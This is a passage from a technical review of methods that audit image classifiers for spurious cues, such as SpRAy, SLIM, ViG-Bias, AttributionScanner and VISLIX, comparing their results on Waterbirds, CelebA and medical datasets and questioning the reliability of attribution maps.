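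The table gives the average of the four group accuracies on the test images, first with true labels and then with SpRAy's. A dash means Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable labels from SpRAy.

| Dataset | Before repair | CFKD, no labels | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
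| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 / – | 65.6 / – | 64.0 / – | 58.2 / – |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 / – | 74.4 / – | 73.0 / – | 73.1 / – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 / – | 77.1 / – | 77.2 / – | 76.9 / – |
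| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 / – | 72.1 / – | 72.6 / – | 63.2 / – |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

Where both kinds of label were available, SpRAy's labels gave a lower score in 14 of 20 comparisons, and the average loss was 2.8 points. The repaired classifier still had a higher average than the original in 19 of the 20. Results for worst-group accuracy were less favourable. On asymmetric Camelyon17, three of the four repairs that used SpRAy's labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to between 32% and 39%.

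Part of the variation in scores is unrelated to the labels. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with them than with the true labels. Delzer and Bender chose the final version of each classifier by its accuracy on validation sets with only two images in the smallest groups, so one lucky prediction could change which version they picked.

DFR did much worse here than on Waterbirds, partly because it had only 32 images to learn from on every dataset except Follicles. Because the classifiers had been trained on these images, they already got nearly all of them right, which left DFR little error to correct. DFR's inventors recommend using images held out from training, but Delzer and Bender did not, so that every method had the same data.

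### Why SpRAy failed on some datasets

SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond, where the cue was sex, or for one version each of CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17. On the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, it put 30 images in a group that should have held ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy performs poorly with complex cues and very small groups.

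Group size can't explain all of the failures. In asymmetric Camelyon17, one class had two equal groups, with 250 images from each hospital. SpRAy assigned only 67% of that class's images to the correct group, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did better on the other class, which was split 490 to 10, but assigning every image in that class to the larger group would already be 98% correct.

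SpRAy also found cues that nobody had planned. In CelebA Blond, it tended to group faces by background colour. In symmetric Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar across them, all of which belonged to one class by chance. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they needed labels for the intended cue. Both cues would be worth checking for an auditor looking for unknown faults.

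Even the successful results took a lot of manual work. K-means and the other automatic algorithms almost never separated the groups, though DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, occasionally did. Delzer and Bender plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They also had to try many network layers. A middle layer worked best for background brightness in Squares, while the last few layers usually worked best for the other datasets. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have repeated their results.

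ExMap succeeded with k-means, but the smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images. An auditor with ten examples of a cue should expect results closer to Delzer and Bender's.

All of the inferred labels in their experiments came from SpRAy, so the results don't directly measure how attribution-weighted embeddings would perform. Small groups would probably still be a problem. AttributionScanner seems to have had about 25 images per slice on Waterbirds, and at that size, ten images with an unusual cue could go unnoticed in a larger slice.

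Weighting might help with the watermark, which was in the same corner of every picture and differed only in opacity. The features of that corner could reflect the difference better than the corner's position on an attribution map. There is less reason to expect an improvement on Camelyon17, where a colour cast covers the whole image. Every cell contains both tissue and tint, so a weighted average of the cells would contain much the same mixture as an ordinary average.

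### Showing another model only the highlighted region

Slice discovery tools such as Domino and FACTS cluster images with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, so they can also describe a slice in words. However, CLIP sees the whole picture, including parts that the classifier ignored. Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024), in *ViG-Bias*, keep only the pixels where the classifier's Grad-CAM map is above a threshold, and then run the existing tool on what is left. (Read literally, their formula returns an image of ones and zeros, but the description only makes sense if the visible pixels keep their values.)

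This method suits an auditor who wants descriptions and already uses one of these tools. But the embedding comes from CLIP, so it reflects what the highlighted region looks like, not how the classifier represents it. The cut-out also has a sharp outline that a weighted average lacks, and CLIP may respond to it.

Marani and colleagues first checked whether the Grad-CAM maps highlight spurious cues. For their CelebA blond-hair classifier, they used an image-segmentation program to outline the hair and face in each photograph. They treated hair as the core feature and the face as the spurious one, since the classifier could use a person's sex to guess hair colour. They then measured the overlap between the brightest part of each map and each outline, dividing the shared area by the total area the two covered. In images from the groups that went against the correlation, the maps overlapped more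 with the face than with the hair.

The test supports using maps to locate this cue, but Marani and colleagues chose the brightness threshold by eye, and the overlap score depends partly on the size of the hair and face. Hair length or style can also indicate a person's sex, so a map that highlights the hair doesn't prove that the classifier used its colour.

To measure the gains, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked images in each discovered slice belonged to the true group. The table also includes Bias-to-Text (B2T), which captions images and looks for words typical of the classifier's errors. NICO++ contains images of objects in varied surroundings, and its three versions have increasingly strong spurious correlations.

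| Tool | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% to 92% | 87% to 90% | 24%, 24%, 24% to 25%, 24%, 25.4% |
| B2T | 92% to 97% | 64% to 70% | not tested |
| FACTS | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 55%, 60.8%, 61% to 60%, 66.7%, 65% |

No score fell, but Domino's gain on Waterbirds is only a fifth of an image per slice. FACTS already had the maximum score on Waterbirds and CelebA, so its gains of four to six points on NICO++ are more informative.

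Marani and colleagues also used the words from B2T to infer groups, then trained a classifier on those groups with Group DRO. Masking the images first raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 87.8% to 91.0%. That is higher than the 88.4% reached with the true groups, which suggests that differences of a few points may depend on the training run.

Another test added the words to CLIP's prompts and had CLIP classify the images without further training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.0% to 63.1% on Waterbirds. On the most skewed version of NICO++, it fell from 77.1% to 74.6%, although the paper claims an improvement on every dataset.

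### Asking people about a few maps

People can judge an attribution map more easily than they can name every possible cue. In *SLIM*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024) show a person a photograph beside a copy with the classifier's region highlighted, and ask which of two descriptions fits that region better. One description is that the region covers part of the predicted object, such as a bird. People don't need to know how the classifier works to answer, although the team used medical experts for images of skin lesions.

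Like AttributionScanner, which Xuan also led, SLIM places images with similar attributions close together, so that one answer can also apply to an image's neighbours. SLIM then reverses the weights. If the map highlights the bird, giving most of the weight to everything else produces an embedding of the scene. For the four-cell picture with one bird cell and three water cells, a map entirely on the bird gives an ordinary weighted embedding of (1, 0) and a reversed one of (0, 1).

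SLIM needs the human answers because the reversed embedding describes the scene only if the original map highlighted the bird. Clusters of the reversed embeddings included forests and ocean views on Waterbirds, and people with glasses on CelebA. SLIM uses these clusters to build a training set in which each core feature appears in different surroundings.

On Waterbirds, annotating 120 images, or 2.5% of the training set, was enough to reach a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. Accuracy was 78.2% with 60 annotated images and 85.9% with 90. Mapping the images in ten dimensions instead of two raised accuracy by 1.5 points with 60 annotations but made no difference with 120. The two-dimensional map therefore seems to lose little accuracy once people have labelled enough images.

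In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024), 5,893 crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions about attribution maps from three datasets. SLIM is the better fit for a team that can look at only about a hundred images, provided that nearby images share a cue.

SLIM and ViG-Bias both need a spurious cue to occupy a particular region of the image. Xuan, Deng and colleagues say that SLIM overlooks colour and lighting, and Marani and colleagues give brightness differences between imaging devices as an example of a cue that isn't confined to one region.

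An auditor who already suspects such a cue can avoid the problem by labelling a few images for the cue itself. *SpurCon* (2026) describes a method that starts from ten hand-labelled images per group and estimates the cue in all the others without attribution maps. Its AUC, the chance that a random image with the cue scores higher than a random image without it, was 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on chest X-rays and 80.9% on skin lesions. On Waterbirds, the method needs 40 labelled images, a third as many as SLIM used for its best result, but someone has to know which cue to label.

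## When attribution maps miss or misstate a cue

AttributionScanner, ExMap and SLIM all depend on attribution maps, so mistakes in the maps can cause errors in the groups they form. A map may highlight a region that the classifier didn't use, or miss the one it did. Some cues have no region to highlight, and people can misread even an accurate map.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

One way to test an attribution method is to train a classifier on a cue chosen in advance and check whether the maps highlight it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with a small convolutional network that distinguished birds from dogs. They placed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

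They computed maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with two reference masks. The ideal mask puts all the attribution on the background. The relaxed mask weights the ideal one by the map that the same method produces for the background without the animal. They measured visual similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

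The methods scored 0.78 to 0.98 against the relaxed mask and 0.063 to 0.70 against the ideal mask. Adebayo and colleagues took the relaxed scores as evidence that the maps identify the background, but the relaxed test is lenient because each method is compared with a mask made partly by that same method. The method with the best relaxed score, 0.98, scored only 0.075 against the ideal mask. It maps the variance of the gradients under added noise, which probably makes its maps mostly near-black and therefore similar to each other.

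Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Median ratings with the three attribution methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people may not make reliable decisions even when a method can reveal a spurious correlation.

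The same study casts doubt on using maps to find wrong labels. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). Participants rejected the classifier trained on flipped labels mainly because of its predictions. An auditor using AttributionScanner should look for wrong labels by comparing the photographs, labels and predictions rather than relying on the heatmap.

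### Maps that ignore part of the network

Some attribution methods in the 2020 study produced maps that hardly depended on the weights in the network's upper layers. These methods change the backward pass and combine only positive contributions. Such a map can look convincing while revealing little about what the network learned.

The two classifiers in the earlier four-cell example differed only in the output layer. An attribution map that ignored that layer would be the same for both, and so would the attribution-weighted embedding.

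An auditor can test for this by replacing the upper layers' weights with random numbers and recomputing the embeddings. If the embeddings barely change, the attribution method is unsuitable. Xuan and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it had done well in sanity checks. Grad-CAM would almost certainly pass this test at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because its channel weights there come directly from the output layer.

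Passing the output-layer randomisation test shows only that the map reflects the network's final step. Wang and Lu's experiments suggest that the lake's influence may already have spread to the cells over the duck by that step. Editing the photograph can reveal this spread, which the randomisation test can't detect.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In the 2020 test, the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help when the user doesn't know the cue. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each case, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

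To confirm that a classifier relied on the artefact, they added the artefact to images the classifier had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the artefact's class. They called a classifier "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

They then compared attribution maps using three main measures, all based on SSIM:

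| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | The spurious classifier's map of an image with the artefact, and a mask of the artefact | The map reveals the artefact |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | The two classifiers' maps of an image without the artefact | Ordinary images give no warning |
| False alarm (FAM) | The two classifiers' maps of an image with the artefact | The normal classifier also looks suspicious |

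FAM-GT, a variant of the last measure, compares the normal classifier's map with the mask of the artefact. The results below are ranges over four attribution methods and three tasks. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.47–0.88 | 0.32–0.75 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.41–0.81 |
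| Blur | 0.13–0.35 | 0.22–0.71 | 0.33–0.73 | not listed |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew where to look, but they also highlighted it in classifiers that did not rely on it. For the dog classifiers, the structural similarity (SSIM) between plain gradient maps and the tag's mask was 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. SSIM may overstate the match because the mask and many gradient maps are mostly black. Even so, a highlighted tag is not enough to show that the classifier used it.

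Guided backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients through, had the highest K-SSD scores for the tag on every task and also the highest FAM scores. Both results would be expected from a method that responds to conspicuous parts of an image whether or not the classifier relies on them.

The CCM scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of ordinary images do not reveal an unknown cue. Yet for three of the four methods, the tag scores were only 0.32 to 0.42, so the two classifiers' maps did differ. An auditor usually has no normal classifier for comparison, and two normal classifiers trained from different random starts might differ just as much. Comparing two such classifiers would show how much of the difference comes from the artefact.

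Both studies are several years old, and neither tested Grad-CAM or grouped images by their attribution maps. Their results therefore don't measure AttributionScanner's reliability, but planting artefacts as they did would be a good way to test it.

### Maps too coarse to separate a bird from the water

Suppose a bird on water fills an 80 by 80 pixel square that starts 50 pixels from the top and left edges of a 224 by 224 pixel image. On a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map, the bird has the area of about six cells but touches 16. Four of those contain only bird, and the other 12 contain both bird and water. If those 12 have high attribution, the classifier may be using the bird or the water.

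Display software hides the map's coarse cells by smoothing them. Drawing the cells over the photograph in flat colours shows the map's actual resolution. If most of the highlighted cells straddle the bird's outline, an auditor should leave the slice unmarked until a test with an edited image shows whether the classifier relies on the background. Using the 14 by 14 grid from one stage earlier helps only somewhat. The same bird then touches 36 cells and fills 16, so the share of those cells that also contain background falls from 75% to 56%.

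A map can also look wrong because people define the cue more broadly than the part the classifier uses. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to some photographs of melanoma. Their classifiers responded mainly to the circle's border, so the maps overlapped little with a mask of the whole artefact.

### Grad-CAM on Waterbirds in 2026

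Newer evidence on Grad-CAM itself is more encouraging. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, June 2026) groups images by the classifier's errors instead of its attribution maps. The classifier is a tree. After a first round of training, correctly classified images go to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch, and each branch of each class gets its own output layer.

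On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the easy landbird branch received 92.3% of landbirds on land. The hard waterbird branch received 74.4% of waterbirds on land, and the easy waterbird branch received 89.5% of waterbirds on water.

Garg and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps for five random images from each branch. In the easy waterbird branch, the maps highlighted the lake and the wake behind the bird. In the hard branch, they highlighted the bird's body, on both water and forest backgrounds. In CelebA, they highlighted the lower face in the easy "blond" branch and the hair in the hard one. In photographs of skin lesions, they highlighted a coloured marker ring in the easy branch and the lesion in the hard one.

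Because the groups did not come from the maps, the match between the groups and the maps is some evidence that Grad-CAM can separate decisions based on the background from decisions based on the bird. A count over all the images would make this evidence stronger, since five examples per branch can't show how often the maps point to the wrong region.

### Cues without a location

Garg and colleagues left two datasets of handwritten digits out of their Grad-CAM comparison because the cues have no particular location. In one, each class has its own colour in 99.5% of the training images. In the other, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Its training set has only a twentieth of the usual number of eights, so the neglected group is a digit rather than a region of the image.

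Their error-based grouping still worked, although a heatmap could not have explained the groups it found. It sent 83.7% of digits with an unusual colour to the hard branch of their class, and 71.4% of the eights.

A global cue can produce a map that seems to show the classifier relying on the object. Suppose a bird fills one of four cells and adds 1 unit of evidence there, while a blue tint over the whole photograph adds 3 units in every cell. The cells then have 4, 3, 3 and 3 units, and their Grad-CAM weights are 0.31, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23. The bird's cell is the brightest part of the map, even though the tint supplied 12 of the 13 units. Software that rescales each map so that its lowest value is black would highlight only the bird's cell.

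The warning sign is nearly equal weights, which an auditor can detect by comparing the highest and lowest weights before the software rescales the map. The auditor should not count images with such weights as evidence that the classifier used the bird.

Blur caused a related problem in the 2022 study. Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background, so the cue did have a location, but the maps matched that region poorly. The region's size can't fully explain the low scores, because most methods in the 2020 study scored 0.44 to 0.70 against a mask of the whole background. The main blur results for hand X-rays are 0.13 to 0.21, but another table in the 2022 paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the low scores call for some caution. Even a perfect map would highlight the background, and a viewer might suspect the scenery rather than the blur.

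Pahde and colleagues show that grouping images can reveal a cue even when it has no specific location. They brightened 10% of the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, creating a cue they considered impossible to locate within the image. Both SpRAy and prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) revealed it. PCX groups images by how much each channel in the network contributed to the prediction. It keeps the largest contribution in each channel, so its description of an image resembles the list of channel scores r_k from the previous section.

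Pahde and colleagues found a similar result for rulers in photographs of skin lesions. Images with rulers formed a cluster when compared by contributions inside the network, but were scattered when compared by whole heatmaps.

An attribution-weighted embedding may also group the brightened X-rays, because the change affects the features in every cell. The auditor would then see a slice whose heatmaps have no region in common and might dismiss it as noise. To make this less likely, the auditor could list each slice's average brightness, colour and sharpness beside its accuracy, and compare these averages with those of other images that have the same predicted class. If a slice stands out on one of these properties, changing that property in the images can test whether it affects the predictions.

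### Cues in only a few images

Xuan and colleagues write that adding clusters and showing a mosaic of summary images ensures that users don't overlook rare slices. The coherence threshold of 0.8 can't guarantee this because, as calculated earlier, a slice can pass with up to 23% of its images relying on an unrelated cue. That is six images in a Waterbirds slice of 26, or 94 in a hair-colour slice of 400. The summary image may not reveal them either, since it represents the slice's average embedding.

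SpRAy had similar trouble with groups of ten images. Grouping images by error can help when the rare images are the ones the classifier gets wrong. Garg and colleagues calculate that if 5% of images contradict the cue and the classifier follows the cue 98% of the time, those images account for about 72% of the errors.

The rare images can still be outnumbered in the hard branch. At the rates reported for Waterbirds, 151 of the training set's 184 landbirds on water would go to the hard branch. Of the 3,498 landbirds on land, 269 would not be in the easy branch, and most of those could go to the hard branch too. Garg and colleagues also name this risk when groups differ greatly in size. Grouping by errors also misses rare cues that lead to correct answers.

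Once an auditor has found a few examples, a program can search for more. Pahde and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the network's internal features for images with and without the cue. This gives a list of weights, h, and each remaining image gets the score

s = Σ_k h_k a_k

where a_k is the image's value for feature k. People check the images with the highest scores and correct their labels, and the program then recalculates the weights. In their tests, the search found images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The best layer to search varied with the cue, so it is worth trying several.

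An auditor who checks only unusual clusters can also miss very common cues. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis. SpRAy clustered the affected recordings together, but the cluster did not look like an outlier because relying on the noise was now normal for that class. An auditor should therefore check the largest clusters within each class as well as the unusual ones.

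### Seeing the expected problem

The 2022 study also tested how a warning affects people's judgement. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same five-point scale as in 2020. The table gives the median ratings.

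| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a user-supplied concept, such as a hospital tag. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious classifier. Attribution maps raised some doubt (without a warning, the median was 3 with maps and 4 with no explanation) but did not lead participants to reject it.

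The warning may also have made people too suspicious. The normal classifier's median rating fell from 4 to 3 both with TCAV scores and with no explanation. A one-point drop on a five-point scale is weak evidence, but it fits confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one already expects.

The same bias could have affected AttributionScanner's Waterbirds test. Xuan and colleagues say the experts set aside their suspicion about the backgrounds, but it could still have influenced them. When a coarse map covers both a gull and the water around it, someone who expects a background problem will probably conclude that the model relies on the water. The hair-colour case is more convincing in this respect, since people are less likely to suspect the mouth in advance.

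A blind test would help measure the bias. The auditor could mix slices from the suspect classifier with slices from one trained on balanced backgrounds and hide which classifier each came from. Readers would write down the cue in each slice before seeing its accuracy or spuriousness score. If they named the background about as often for both classifiers, their descriptions would be poor evidence that the suspect classifier relies on it.

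### Grouped maps and human checks

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods can be unreliable and say that human checks reduce the risk.

Grouping the maps also solves one of the problems that Adebayo and colleagues describe. A practitioner who inspects maps one at a time has to pick an image that contains the cue and explain the class that the cue predicts. AttributionScanner includes every image in the dataset and explains the class that the classifier chose, which will usually be the one that the cue predicts if the cue determined the answer. However, the dataset still has to contain the cue. If none of an auditor's X-rays have a hospital tag, grouping their maps can't reveal that the classifier relies on tags.

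Grouping also reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each map had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most maps in a slice of 26 were wrong would be about 1 in 7,000. But many mistakes are systematic. A method that highlights hospital tags whether or not the classifier uses them would make the same mistake on every tagged image. This could produce a large, coherent slice, and the agreement among its maps would make the false alarm more convincing.

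Human checks help most when they add information the maps lack. For example, a radiologist may recognise that a highlighted mark is a scanner label. Pahde and colleagues rely on such experts because an unusual cluster can reflect valid but rare medical evidence. Looking at more heatmaps from the same method adds much less, since they can share the same fault.

It is still unclear whether people judge grouped maps more accurately than individual ones. Participants in the 2020 and 2022 studies did not see grouped maps, and Xuan and colleagues' ten experts had no comparison group. A direct test would show some people grouped maps and others the same maps in random order. It would need to include normal classifiers as well as ones with planted cues, because otherwise a person who reported a problem every time would get a perfect score.

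## Comparison with methods that find other kinds of failure

Grouping images by attribution may scatter errors with other causes, such as wrong labels or an unfamiliar species, across many slices. Other slice discovery methods group images by their errors, by features from a second model, or by named concepts. VISLIX, which presents one such method, runs it alongside AttributionScanner on the same bird dataset.

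### How VISLIX groups and explains errors

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, describe a system for object detectors, which are programs that find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each one. A car detector makes a false positive when it draws a box around something that is not a car, and a false negative when it misses a car. VISLIX groups these mistakes in four steps:

1. Cut out the box for each mistake and each correct detection, along with a surrounding region twice its size. Take three slightly different crops of each.
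2. Run the crops through the image encoder of BLIP-2, a vision-language model (one trained on images and text together). Average the three embeddings of each region, then join the list for the box to the list for its surroundings.
3. Reduce the embeddings of the mistakes to ten numbers with UMAP and cluster them with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. Isolated mistakes stay outside every slice.
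4. Add a correct detection to a slice if it lies closer to one of the slice's mistakes than those mistakes typically lie to their own nearest neighbours.

One can use the correct detections to calculate the slice's precision (the share of boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found).

Language models then write an explanation for each slice. For each mistake in the slice, LLaVA, which answers questions about images, describes the object, its surroundings, the weather and the light. GPT-3.5 receives these answers, sends LLaVA up to ten more questions, and writes a probable cause. To explain the whole slice, the program keeps up to 80% of these explanations, choosing those closest to the average, and GPT-3.5 summarises them in at most 70 words.

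None of these steps uses the detector's internal features or gradients. The slices therefore reflect how BLIP-2 represents the mistakes, and the explanations are model-generated guesses that use no information about how the detector produced its output.

Yan and colleagues asked six experts in driver-assistance systems to rate the explanations. They agreed that an explanation was correct in 65% of ratings, were neutral in 21% and disagreed in 14%. According to one poor explanation, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Most of the underlying explanations correctly described the detector as finding only part of the dog, with towels and pillows nearby. GPT-3.5 apparently combined these two facts wrongly. Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes, and the design lets developers swap them in.

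The main practical test was to repair a person detector. The researchers took eight slices from the detector, found training images that resembled them, and trained the detector on those images for one more pass. Its mean average precision, an overall score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788. One more pass through the original training data lowered it to 0.727, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. However, the slices came from the same validation images used to calculate the final score, which may have inflated the result.

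### VISLIX and AttributionScanner on Waterbirds

A bird classifier doesn't output bounding boxes, so Yan and colleagues used the dataset's boxes around the birds and adjusted the prompts for classification. They ran AttributionScanner and VISLIX on the 1,199 validation images, using a classifier with the same 85.74% accuracy as the one in AttributionScanner's original test. AttributionScanner produced 46 slices with an average accuracy of 86.90%, and VISLIX produced 28 with an average of 84.93%.

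The paper doesn't state whether VISLIX clustered all the images or only the 171 errors, as it does for detectors. The average of 84.93% suggests all of them, because slices built around errors would normally have much lower accuracy than the dataset as a whole.

They then examined the seven AttributionScanner slices and five VISLIX slices with an accuracy below 70%. The last column gives the background cue for each AttributionScanner slice and a shortened version of the generated explanation for each VISLIX slice. The species names come from the dataset's records.

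| Slice | Accuracy | Typical error | Cue or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributionScanner 4 | 7.7% | Landbird called waterbird | Water background |
| AttributionScanner 38 | 19.4% | Landbird called waterbird | Water background |
| AttributionScanner 15 | 38.2% | Landbird called waterbird | Water background |
| AttributionScanner 12 | 46.9% | Waterbird called landbird | Land background |
| AttributionScanner 32 | 47.4% | Landbird called waterbird | Water background |
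| AttributionScanner 26 | 53.8% | Landbird called waterbird | Water background |
| AttributionScanner 43 | 69.6% | Landbird called waterbird | Water background |
| VISLIX 1 (gadwalls, mallards) | 58.3% | Waterbird called landbird | Ducks away from water; the classifier relies on sky or forest |
| VISLIX 16 (towhees) | 60.0% | "Waterbird" called landbird | Birds in forest or sky; the classifier links forest and branches with landbirds |
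| VISLIX 18 | 64.3% | Landbird called waterbird | Birds near water; the classifier links water, boats and wooden posts with waterbirds |
| VISLIX 5 (kingfishers) | 66.7% | Landbird called waterbird | Birds near water; the classifier links water and reflections with waterbirds |
| VISLIX 23 | 68.8% | Landbird called waterbird | Birds near or over water, often with spread wings; the classifier misreads behaviour such as drying wings |

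Yan and colleagues conclude that AttributionScanner focuses on spurious background correlations, while VISLIX also reveals weaknesses tied to species, scenes and wrong labels. They found little overlap between the two systems' slices and consider the systems complementary.

AttributionScanner and VISLIX group images differently because their embeddings differ. If the classifier mislabels a kingfisher because of a lake in the image, AttributionScanner groups that image with other images of lakes. VISLIX crops around the bird regardless of what the classifier used, so it groups the image with other kingfishers.

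### Does VISLIX find a wider range of faults?

The written explanations only weakly support the wider claim, because all five attribute the errors at least partly to the scenery. The evidence about species comes from the dataset's records, and Yan and colleagues themselves noticed the wrong labels. Towhees are landbirds, but the dataset labels the ones in slice 16 as waterbirds. The classifier correctly called them landbirds, so the generated explanation gave a reason for an error that hadn't happened.

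The explanation for slice 23 has a different problem. Waterbirds images are composites, so no bird was drying its wings beside the water in its picture. Spread wings may still confuse the classifier, but the claim about behaviour near water came from the language models.

The errors in Slice 1 could come from the species or from the background. The slice contains gadwalls and mallards away from water, which a classifier that relies on water would get wrong. Counting how often the classifier recognises gadwalls and mallards on water would show which explanation is right. If it recognises them there, the background is causing the errors, and if it fails there too, it probably hasn't learned these species. The dataset has the necessary labels, but the comparison doesn't include this count.

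The number of problem slices depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 65% instead of 70%, AttributionScanner would have six problem slices and VISLIX three. At 60%, AttributionScanner would still have six and VISLIX would have one.

A more useful comparison would be how many of the 171 errors each set of slices contains. The accuracies give only a minimum. For example, an AttributionScanner slice with 7.7% accuracy must contain at least 13 images, 12 of them misclassified. This calculation gives at least 98 errors for AttributionScanner's seven slices, or 57% of the total, and at least 18 for VISLIX's five, though the true number for VISLIX could be much higher.

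Selecting slices by low accuracy also puts AttributionScanner at a disadvantage. In its hair-colour test, a 70% accuracy limit would have excluded the faulty slices that had perfect accuracy. AttributionScanner also found mislabelled faces in that test, so VISLIX is not the only method that can find wrong labels. VISLIX may have had the advantage on Waterbirds because the wrong labels were all on one kind of bird and VISLIX groups birds by appearance.

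The AttributionScanner results seem to come from a new run, because the slices don't match those in Xuan and colleagues' paper. The least accurate slice was 38 in the paper but is 4 here, and slice 32 relied on land in the paper but relies on water here. Repeating the runs of both systems would show which slices are stable.

Four of the five people who developed AttributionScanner also worked on VISLIX. They knew how to run both systems properly, but they also chose the dataset, the cut-off and the way of describing the slices. The results support the claim that the two systems group errors differently. They are weak evidence that VISLIX finds more kinds of fault, because the comparison covers one classifier and twelve slices, and no outside users judged the results.

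### Grouping images by how they look to CLIP

VISLIX is one of several methods that cluster images in the embedding space of a separate model. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups images that have similar CLIP embeddings and that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways. For each group, it then picks the closest phrase from a list.

FACTS, by Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), adds a step before clustering that trains the classifier to rely more on whatever cue is easiest to learn, so that images that contradict the cue stand out more. This helps when the original classifier uses the cue only some of the time. However, the slices then describe an exaggerated version of the classifier, so an auditor still has to check how much the original relies on the cue.

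In the ViG-Bias tests, 100% of the top-ranked images in FACTS's Waterbirds slices belonged to the right group, compared with 90% for Domino.

Both methods can miss a cue that CLIP represents poorly, such as a faint scanner mark. They can also group images by something the classifier ignores. If a classifier fails on small birds, and most small birds are in forests, CLIP may describe the slice as "forest".

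A large object in the foreground causes another difficulty, because it tends to dominate the CLIP embedding and hide the surroundings. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, deal with this by subtracting the average embedding of the class. If e_x is the embedding of an image and e_c is the average for its class, they cluster the difference:

r_x = e_x − e_c

The features shared by all dogs of one breed should largely cancel out, leaving background features such as the sofa, the snow or the grass. The rest of the method resembles VISLIX. UMAP reduces each difference to ten numbers, HDBSCAN clusters the results, and GPT-5 mini uses five words to describe a collage of ten images from each cluster. The clustering also includes correctly classified images, so a cluster shows how well the classifier does in a particular setting.

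Subtracting the average works less well if nearly every image of a class has the same background. Suppose two numbers record the scene, with (1, 0) for water and (0, 1) for land, and the bird adds the same amount to every image in its class. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, the scene part of their average is (0.95, 0.05). Subtracting it leaves:
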